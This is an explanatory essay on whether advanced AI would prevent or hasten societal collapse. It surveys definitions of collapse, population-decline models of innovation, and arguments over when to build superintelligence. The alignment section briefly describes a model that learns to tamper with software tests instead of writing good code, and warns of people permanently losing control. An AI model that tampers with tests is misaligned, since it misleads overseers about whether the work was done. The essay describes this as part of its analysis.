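# Would advanced AI bring on or prevent a collapse of society?

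## What collapse means and why the order of events matters

Historians, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have made competing arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the collapse of society. Some expect AI to rescue societies from decline, while others expect it to bring on a financial crash or a political breakdown. Others ask what would happen if a collapse came first and the survivors had to build or rebuild AI. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "collapse" means, since people use the word for anything from a bad year on the stock market to human extinction.

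### What counts as a collapse

Discussions of collapse usually start from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means how many ranks, specialised jobs and institutions a society has, and how far a central authority coordinates them. A level is established if the society has held it, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore treats the Carolingian Empire, which Charlemagne assembled around 800 and his grandsons divided, as a failed attempt at an empire rather than a collapse. The loss must also be substantial and take no more than a few decades; he classes anything milder or slower as weakness and decline. The signs he lists are fewer social ranks, less specialised work, weaker control from the centre,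 less trade and information moving between regions, less monumental building, and a smaller territory under any one government.

The Western Roman Empire is the standard example of collapse. In 400, a single administration taxed and defended land from Britain to North Africa. By the end of that century, the administration was gone and smaller kingdoms held its provinces. Rome also shows a weakness in defining collapse as quick, since even by a short count its collapse took most of a lifetime. *How Civilizations Fall*, which sets out a rival theory, objects that many of Tainter's own examples took centuries and look more like progressive disintegration than a quick drop to a simpler, stable state. The speed of collapse also matters for AI, because a new technology has far more time to arrive partway through a collapse that lasts three hundred years than one that lasts ten.

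A definition based on complexity also leaves open whether a collapse is bad for anyone. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, by researchers at the University of British Columbia, gives the example of the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which would count as collapse on the usual definition but which most people would celebrate. The paper instead proposes that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. For the cases people fear, the two definitions mostly cover the same events. In what follows, collapse means a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political and economic organisation, larger than a recession or a change of government.

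People often use "collapse" for several lesser events. A recession is a fall in output and employment that lasts months or a few years. The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months and left every institution in place. A financial crisis is a sudden failure of credit and asset markets. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, banks grew afraid to lend to one another, and a deep recession spread across much of the world, yet governments kept collecting taxes and paying pensions. Such a crisis may lead to a collapse, but that one did not. A revolution replaces the rulers and often the constitution too, but the state can survive largely intact. When Parisian crowds drove out King Louis-Philippe in February 1848, a republic took over the same ministries, courts and army.

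The Soviet Union is harder to classify. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations for collapse, lists it as a recent case. In 1991 the state broke into fifteen countries amid a severe economic slump. But most of the successor republics kept their ministries, schools and power grids, so someone applying Tainter's definition strictly might call it a partial collapse.

A collapse differs from extinction because it leaves survivors, who may rebuild. The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago led to the extinction of all the dinosaurs except the ancestors of today's birds. Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction or any equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Most disasters would probably be less severe than that. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), an essay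 from a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, quotes a 2008 survey whose median respondent put the chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people at 10 per cent, and the chance of their causing extinction at 1 per cent. These figures are guesses, but they show why collapse needs to be treated separately from extinction.

### Advanced AI and alignment

Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people. Today's leading systems are large language models, which companies train first on huge amounts of text and then by rewarding them for success at tasks. Training takes data centres full of specialised chips. It produces a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can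 copy and run the model.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards what the makers can measure. A model rewarded for passing a set of software tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, since both can earn the same score. In a weak system, this kind of failure is a nuisance. Many researchers fear that in a system able to run companies or laboratories, it could end with people permanently losing control. That would be an existential catastrophe but not necessarily a collapse, because the factories and power stations might all keep working but no longer serve people.

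By late 2026 AI was near this level in some kinds of work and clearly short of it in others. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's earlier chart showed these horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check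 of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes a model putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, though the newest models had gone from clearly below standard to borderline within a year. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

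### Three orders of events

Advanced AI could arrive before, during, or after a collapse. The order affects who builds it, what they have to build it with, how hard they are racing, and how much they know about safety.

If advanced AI comes before any collapse, today's developers will build it, mainly a few American companies and their Chinese competitors. Investors and customers fund them, and their chips come through a supply chain that depends on peace and open trade. Their rivalry is commercial, but it is also part of a contest between states. Knowledge of alignment is incomplete, though specialists are working on it and outside groups such as METR check some of the results. A collapse could still follow, and AI might help cause it, help defend against it, or be among the things people lose.

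A collapse already in progress would change most of this. Private investors would have less money or be less willing to invest it, and governments with armies would become the more likely funders. If war or broken trade cut off the supply of new chips, AI developers would have to rely on those already installed. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that large disasters raise the chance of war, and that war brings public money for technology, a greater willingness to take risks, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult. Its evidence comes mostly from nuclear programmes that grew out of international conflict, including the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 workers and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars, and Pakistan's bomb programme.

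Parts of the nuclear analogy no longer fit. The Center thought governments were the most plausible builders of AGI, or would at least control its development. Companies have built the leading models instead, and they are racing one another without a war between great powers to push them. War might therefore speed up AI development less than it did nuclear weapons, but it could still do harm by removing restraints. Alignment research would survive in papers and in what researchers know, but a government that feared defeat would have less patience for the results, and outside testers might lose access to the models.

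If society collapses before advanced AI is built, the people who eventually build it may not yet be born, and their states may not yet exist. They would have little spare wealth, and before training a large model they would have to restore chip manufacture, which now depends on specialised suppliers in many countries. The Center expects survivors to relearn industry from written records but is not sure they would have the resources or social organisation to rebuild it. It also considers technology more likely to return than democracy, because conflict forces rivals to acquire technology. Knowledge of alignment would be hard to preserve, since much of it is held in digital files that decay without maintenance and in the memories of a small number of specialists. A milder collapse might spare some data centres and copies of existing models, and survivors would then start from roughly the level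 of 2026. A catastrophic setback, meaning a disaster that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a century earlier, would leave them almost nothing to start from.

### What "collapse first" can still mean

When the Center published its essay in 2013, a reader could imagine society collapsing long before anyone knew how to build advanced AI. That is much harder to imagine now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expect the "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

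The dates in these forecasts may well slip. The largest single influence on the forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues take from it the estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

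These forecasts could be wrong by many years, however, without changing the order of events. Tainter counts a collapse as rapid if it takes a few decades. A collapse that began in 2027 and moved at that pace would still be under way in the 2040s, so advanced AI would have to come many years later than forecast to arrive only after it was over. "Collapse first" therefore now mostly means a shock within the next few years, such as a major war or a pandemic, severe enough to break the AI companies or their supply of chips. It can also mean a much slower decline that AI fails to stop, perhaps because progress stalls before advanced AI arrives, or because the technology doesn't help with whatever is causing the decline.

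### Two questions and the main views

Writers on this subject often conflate the question of whether AI changes the chance of a collapse with the question of whether a collapse changes how AI turns out. A person can consistently believe that AI makes collapse less likely and that a collapse, if it came anyway, would make AI more dangerous. Wages, asset prices and past revolutions are evidence on the first question, while the second depends on how companies and governments would behave under pressure and on what knowledge would survive. The two questions are connected if AI itself sets off a crash or a war, because that changes the conditions in which people build the next models.

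On whether AI changes the chance of collapse, the main views are these:

- Shrinking populations will produce too few new ideas to keep innovation going, so AI has to arrive in time to take over the work.
- Advanced AI, provided it is aligned, would remove or reduce other threats to society, such as pandemics and war.
- The social scientist Peter Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, expects AI to leave many highly educated people without the careers they trained for, and the most frustrated of them to organise revolts.
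- AI could cause a financial crisis, whether because investors have paid too much for it or because automation cuts the wages that keep businesses in customers.
- AI could strengthen the kind of inequality that, on some readings of history, brought down earlier states.

On whether collapse changes how AI turns out, there are fewer:

- Stagnation or disaster would give researchers more time to make AI safe, or, according to opponents of this view, would make rivalry worse and prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers.
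- A society that had to build advanced AI again after a collapse would face the alignment problem a second time, probably without most of what its predecessors had learned.

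## The view that AI must arrive before population decline stops innovation

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, argues that falling birth rates will nearly stop innovation for centuries unless AI arrives in time to do the work of the missing people. He made this case in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a 2023 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. His first premise is that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. People find the easiest ideas first, which should slow progress, but a richer world that knows more can search harder. Hanson thinks these two effects have roughly cancelled out. Firms and governments have long tried to raise the rate in other ways, but he thinks they have had little success, so he expects this relationship to last.

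The second premise is that a shrinking population will innovate less. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and fertility in most of the world is already below that or heading there. Hanson expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, and the economy to shrink with it. There would then be fewer innovations each year, and innovation would recover only well after fertility did, "plausibly many centuries later". Cheap human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing workers and researchers, but somebody has to invent it first, and the supply of future innovation is limited.

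### How much innovation is left

To estimate that supply, Hanson assumes that the world economy grows exponentially until the peak and then shrinks exponentially forever. Total output during the decline is then finite, even over an infinite future, and so is total innovation, which is proportional to output. He then asks how many more years of ordinary growth would have produced the same amount of innovation.

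Call the growing economy's doubling time D and the shrinking economy's halving time H, and let both produce 1 unit a year at the peak. With continued growth, output t years later is 2^(t/D), and the total over T years is

(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

In the shrinking economy output is 2^(−t/H), and the total over all future time is H / ln 2. Setting the two totals equal gives D × (2^(T/D) − 1) = H, so 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives Hanson's formula:

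T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

He uses 23.9 years for D, roughly the world economy's doubling time since 1980. To estimate H, he uses population as a proxy for the economy and assumes a generation lasts 30 years. At a fertility of 1.48, each generation is about 70 per cent the size of the one before, so the population halves in two generations and H is 60 years. H/D is then 2.51, the base-2 logarithm of 3.51 is 1.81, and T is 43.3 years. With the 30 years of growth before the peak, the world has about 73 years' worth of innovation left.

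| Halving time (H) | Fertility | Years' worth after the peak | Total, with a peak in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 120 years | about 1.77 | 61.9 | 91.9 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 for the slowest decline, which fits a replacement rate of 2.0. The 2.1 behind his other figures gives 1.77.)

Because H is inside a logarithm, making the decline four times slower adds only 34 years. The date of the peak matters more, because each year of delay adds a full year. United Nations projections put the peak in the 2080s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. A peak 60 years after Hanson wrote would raise his central figure to about 103.

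These totals measure amounts of innovation, not calendar time. In the central case, an invention that needs 60 years' worth of innovation would take about 100 calendar years, because half the work would fall in the shrinking phase. An invention that needs 80 years' worth would never arrive. "Pause" is a slightly misleading word, since the model describes a long, gradual decline in innovation. Sixty years after the peak, the world would still produce half as many innovations a year as at the peak, and after two centuries a tenth as many.

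### The loss of scale

In the formula, output falls only as fast as population. In a companion essay, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson argues that output would eventually fall faster, because over generations a growing economy adopts methods that are profitable only at large scale, with high fixed costs and low costs per unit. A chip factory, for example, costs the same to build whether it serves eight billion customers or four billion, so halving the number of customers doubles the building cost per chip. At some point producers would do better to go back to smaller plants and more expensive goods.

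Hanson expects something similar with large, complicated systems. Their owners now periodically replace them outright, but in a shrinking economy they would keep patching them at rising cost or give them up. The workforce would also be older and have more retired people to support, and a general mood of decline might make conflict more likely. Hanson lists some gains too: each person would inherit more capital, and there would be less congestion and environmental damage. He doesn't estimate the size of the losses or the gains, so the loss of scale is only a plausible reason to think the decline would be steeper than the table assumes.

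### Jones's empty planet

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar result with a standard model of economic growth. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from three assumptions. Output depends on the number of people and the stock of ideas; the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the number of people; and population falls at a steady rate, η. If population were constant, ideas and incomes would grow at a constant rate forever. When it falls, the growth rate falls with it, so that if income per person grows at a rate g today, it grows at g × e^(−ηt) after t years. Added up over all future time, that growth comes to g/η, and income per person levels off at

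e^(g/η) times its present level.

If incomes now grow by 1 per cent a year and population falls by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling on incomes is e (about 2.7) times today's level.

In a second version of the model, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With estimates of that effect from case studies of research, incomes level off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Jones reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling in this version, and about 250 years in the simpler one. His formulas give those figures when population falls by half a per cent a year; at 1 per cent, the plateau comes sooner. He calls the outcome the Empty Planet because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

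In these models, continuing population decline puts a ceiling on living standards. A small but stable population would keep producing ideas, and its living standards would rise without limit, though ever more slowly in the second version. When Jones lets parents in the model choose how many children to have, he also finds a point of no return. A society that adopts the best possible policy early enough returns to growth, but one that waits too long stays trapped even if it adopts that policy later.

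The same family of models gives the opposite result once machines can do the work of people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, explains that growth in these models stays close to population growth because people are the input that investment cannot increase. AI that could substitute for human labour would remove that limit, and growth would then accelerate. Jones's plateau is therefore a prediction for a world without advanced AI, and Hanson uses the idea in the same way. How far AI would lift the limit depends on which tasks it does not automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attribute a milder acceleration to "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back output however fast everything else becomes.

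### Will the population keep falling?

Both arguments depend on a population decline that lasts for generations. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think one has probably begun, since they estimate that humanity is now likely to be below replacement fertility for the first time. Their model of 236 countries and territories separates a worldwide component of fertility from each country's own trend. The worldwide component peaked in 1978, while 219 of the national trends point downwards and none is levelling off. The economists were surprised that the fall has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women.

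None of the usual explanations fits that pattern, so the two economists conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, average fertility can also change quickly. If half the women in a generation have one child fewer than they otherwise would, fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. The economists see nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back towards 2.1. They guess that East Asia will stay near 1 and Latin America near 1.2, with only very religious societies staying at 1.8.

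Past recoveries in fertility have mostly not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again.

A permanent decline is still a strong assumption. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If groups like that keep their high birth rates and their children stay in the group, they will eventually make up most of the population and end the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise say that AI or a shift in the make-up of the population could overturn their guesses. Such a population shift would probably take several generations, so it limits the length of Hanson's pause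 more than it affects the first century.

### Do fewer people mean fewer ideas?

Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson has cause and effect backwards. Better farming and medicine allowed populations to grow, so population and innovation would have risen together even if larger populations did not increase innovation. One reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, which by the reader's figures halved Europe's population.

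The objection weakens the historical case that innovation is strictly proportional to population. If part of the correlation runs from innovation to population, then halving the population should cut innovation by less than half. But it doesn't show that innovation is independent of population. Europe's population recovered after the plague, and in the meantime Europeans could learn from the rest of Eurasia, whereas the decline Hanson describes is worldwide and lasts for centuries. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that isolated Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such cases had limited importance for the world as a whole.

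Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues pose a more serious challenge in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), which compares birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 27 per cent higher GDP per working-age adult, and total GDP was no lower. They think a shortage of young workers pushed firms to adopt labour-saving machines, and they find more patents for such technology where birth rates were low.

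They also use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young workers from the effect of having fewer people overall. Military deaths were mostly of young men, while civilian deaths were of people of all ages. Losing 1 per cent of the population through military deaths was associated with GDP per person about 9.5 per cent higher by 1985, and losing the same share through civilian deaths with GDP per person about 3.5 per cent lower. The civilian figure comes closest to measuring what happens when a country simply has fewer people, and its direction is consistent with Hanson and Jones's view. But with only 31 countries, it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

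The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts the main result because, in the headline comparison between countries, it loses statistical significance once the researchers control for education, urbanisation and region. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, objects that nothing in the data resembles today's lowest fertility rates. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that their findings describe the past and that much faster declines lie ahead. Jones's model concerns the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas. Even with better statistics, comparing one country with another cannot test what happens when that total shrinks, because world population grew throughout those decades and a country with few births could import ideas from everywhere else.

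Another reader suggested that with better institutions, innovators might achieve more even if the world had a tenth of its present population. If reforms doubled the number of ideas each person produces, the ceiling on income in Jones's simpler model would rise from 2.7 to 7.4 times today's level. In his second version, it would rise from 1.6–1.9 times to 1.9–2.5 times. In Hanson's central case, doubling the innovation from each unit of output would keep yearly innovation at or above its old peak for another 60 years. Reform alone could prevent stagnation only if it kept raising output per researcher as fast as population fell, indefinitely. But if an invention such as AI could prevent stagnation, it would have to arrive only once, and another 60 years could be enough.

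### From stagnation to collapse

Even if Hanson and Jones are right about innovation, the result would be stagnation rather than collapse. In Jones's model nobody becomes poorer, and the last generations are richer than people today. World population would also fall too slowly to count as a rapid loss. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), a paper on possible causes of extinction, projects that if fertility stayed at 1.35 children per woman, the population would not fall below 10,000 until the year 3000. With fertility at 0.6, extinction would come within 500 years. Such projections assume that nobody changes their behaviour for centuries and that no high-fertility group survives.

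Single countries could shrink much faster. In the passage that Smith quotes, Fernández-Villaverde calculates that a population with a fertility rate of 1.56 children per woman eventually shrinks by about 0.9 per cent a year, leaving 40 per cent of it after a century. At a rate of 0.75, close to South Korea's, it shrinks by 3.35 per cent a year, leaving 3.5 per cent after a century. Without immigration, a country shrinking that fast would lose half its people roughly every twenty years, which is rapid even by Tainter's definition.

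Population decline is most likely to break a state through its finances, because the government still owes its debts and pensions when it has fewer taxpayers. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde lists social security and public debt payments among the things that suffer when total GDP falters. Acemoglu and colleagues cite UN projections that China, Japan and South Korea will lose 20 to 30 per cent of their people by 2050, with those aged 65 and over making up 30 to 40 per cent of the population. A government in that position could cut pensions, raise taxes, default or admit more immigrants. All four are unpopular, but states have survived each of them, and Japan's institutions have held up through more than a decade of falling population.

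A smaller population is also more vulnerable to other disasters. Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that a flourishing far future depends on humanity staying numerous enough to survive threats that would wipe out a smaller population. On this account, low fertility weakens a society, but something else causes its collapse. This claim is more modest than Elon Musk's, quoted in Weil's *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2023), that population collapse is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming".

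### Will AI meet the deadline?

In 2023 Hanson doubted that AI would arrive before population decline stopped innovation. He expected at most a century's worth of further innovation, perhaps half that, and thought human-level AI would be "quite a challenge" to achieve in that time. In 2019 AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, had already recorded him as thinking AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several.

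Hanson's doubt now looks too strong. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about 25 years before Hanson's population peak and more than 50 years before the UN's. Even if that forecast is twenty years too early, AI would arrive while the population is still growing. One reason for the discrepancy is that Hanson's model measures progress by the output of the whole economy, and AI has drawn far more than its share of money and talent. The world economy took about 24 years to double, while METR's time horizons for AI have been doubling every few months.

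AI has not yet met Hanson's condition, since the best models of late 2026 probably cannot do all the work of AI research. His condition also requires AI cheap enough to replace people across the economy, including in elder care and road repair. Research matters most to his argument because AI that sustained innovation could help solve the other problems.

Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, distinguishes three futures: AI progress slows dramatically, robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or superintelligence changes the world beyond prediction. Hanson's problem remains only in the first. Progress might slow for technical reasons, or because of a popular ban on AI, while fertility keeps falling. Hanson warned that deliberately slowing AI would make the deadline harder to meet. But if current forecasts are even roughly right, a delay of ten or twenty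 years would still end before the population peaked.

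## The view that advanced AI would remove other threats to society

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause a society to collapse within months, whereas population decline gives it generations to respond. Some writers conclude that it would be safer to develop advanced AI sooner, because an aligned superintelligence could end or reduce most such sudden threats and each year without one adds avoidable risk. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that such a system could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons.

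The case is strongest over long periods, because small risks compound. A civilisation with a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, points out that if this background risk never falls below some fixed level, extinction is eventually certain. Humanity should then build superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it is, because any chance of survival is better than none. The argument assumes that nothing else, such as disarmament or better control of pathogens, could bring the risk down, and it leaves open when superintelligence should be built.

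### State risk and step risk

The question of timing depends on a distinction between state risks and step risks, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient runs a small risk of death every day. Bypass surgery carries a large risk once, and then the danger is mostly over. The patient might get a better surgeon by waiting, but could die first.

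*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quantifies this trade-off. It assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by one percentage point. For the state risks it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which include a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and the same from climate change. All the state risks together come to about 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, he also judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

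The better argument for hurrying is that aligned superintelligence could guide humanity through the dangers of other new technologies. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, and other human-made dangers bring the total to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. The 2022 paper treats these as step risks too, so if aligned superintelligence came first, humanity could have one dangerous transition to survive unaided instead of several. But hurrying would also leave less time for alignment research. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 per cent risk is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, about a tenth of the paper's estimate of the gain from alignment research.

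Delay is therefore better on the paper's own figures, but the gain of one point a year is a guess. Engineered pathogens are also hard to class as a step risk, because once many laboratories can make one, the danger recurs every year.

### How long a delay pays

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on the assumptions. Let r be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, and let p(t) be the one-time risk from launching superintelligence in year t. Assume that a successful launch ends both dangers. The chance of getting through safely is then

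(1 − r)^t × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting one more year improves that chance if

p(t) − p(t+1) > r × (1 − p(t+1)).

The left side is the yearly fall in AI risk. The right side is r multiplied by the chance that the later launch would succeed, because another catastrophe causes no additional loss if AI would have destroyed the future anyway. When AI risk is small, the right side is almost equal to r, so delay is worthwhile only while AI risk falls by more than r per year.

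If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it drops by two percentage points in the first year and by less each year after that.

| Yearly non-AI risk (r) | AI risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait | Chance of getting through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
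| 3% | 24% | none | 80% |

The speed of safety work matters as much as r. If AI risk fell by only 1 per cent of its level each year and r were also 1 per cent, waiting would not reduce the total risk, because the risk from other dangers would build up faster than AI risk fell.

### If the danger is collapse

In this calculation, r is the chance of an existential catastrophe. A collapse of society is more likely but leaves survivors, so using the chance of a collapse as r would treat the two outcomes as equally bad and make hurrying look better than it is.

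The remedy is to replace r with w × c, where c is the yearly chance of collapse and w is the fraction of the future's expected value that a collapse would destroy. If c is 1 per cent and w is 0.1, the best wait is 29 years. It falls to 14 years if w is 0.5, and to 8 if w is 1, which means a collapse is as bad as extinction.

The right weight, w, depends on what a person values. For someone concerned with humanity's long-term future, w is mainly the chance that civilisation never recovers, or recovers in a permanently worse form. Someone concerned with people now alive would count the deaths and the survivors' hardship, so a collapse that killed half the world's people would have a weight of at least 0.5 even if civilisation later recovered completely. A collapse could also change the risk from AI, since different people would build it under different pressures. The case for hurrying is therefore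 strongest for someone who thinks collapse is likely and recovery doubtful.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches much shorter waits by counting only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

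(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he uses ordinary mortality of 2.5 per cent a year in place of r. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a wait of about eight months, compared with 29 years in the table above for an r of 0.1 per cent. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years.

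Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects rapid safety gains in the first months after an AGI system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. In many of his scenarios, the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

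Almost all of the paper's case for urgency comes from ageing and disease. A society with no chance of war or collapse would have nearly the same reason to hurry, so the paper gives little support to the idea that societies need AI to survive.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a much longer life, and thinks developers should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that in the surgery analogy, a social planner decides on the operation and the patient's preferences don't count.

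Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Including them would change the result greatly. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so anyone who gives most weight to the long-term future would again count only the existential risk in r, and would again favor waiting decades unless that risk is high.

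### Growth that raises risk and then lowers it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider faster progress in all technology together. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and the total risk is the sum of the yearly risks. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total, provided that the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping at today's level would also make catastrophe certain, because today's risk would continue forever.

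To explain why risk might fall, the two economists add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and also the most that society could consume. The planner keeps a share x of that for consumption, C, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is δ, and k is a constant. A higher α means technology raises risk more steeply, and a higher β means sacrifices for safety reduce it more. In the model, β must be greater than α, so that a society that held consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

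The outcome depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is above 1. A poor society in the model spends nothing on safety, so risk rises with technology. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety and risk falls. Risk falls fast enough to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

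In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also added much more than one percentage point to the one-time risk from AI, it would leave humanity worse off.

The result is also hard to apply to AI because it assumes that safety technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Speeding up AI alone could have the opposite effect. The effect of speed is also less clear when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference unless policy responds to it. If running several risky projects at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster can raise the total risk. In a newer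 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth below that rate reduces consumption without making anyone safer.

The model's planner also spends the right amount on safety, but real governments may not. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Actual safety spending looks far too low by the standards of such models. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk averages more than 8 per cent of GDP across a range of simulations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think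 the true figure was much higher, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times Ord's estimate to reach 8 per cent.

### Debt, climate and pandemics

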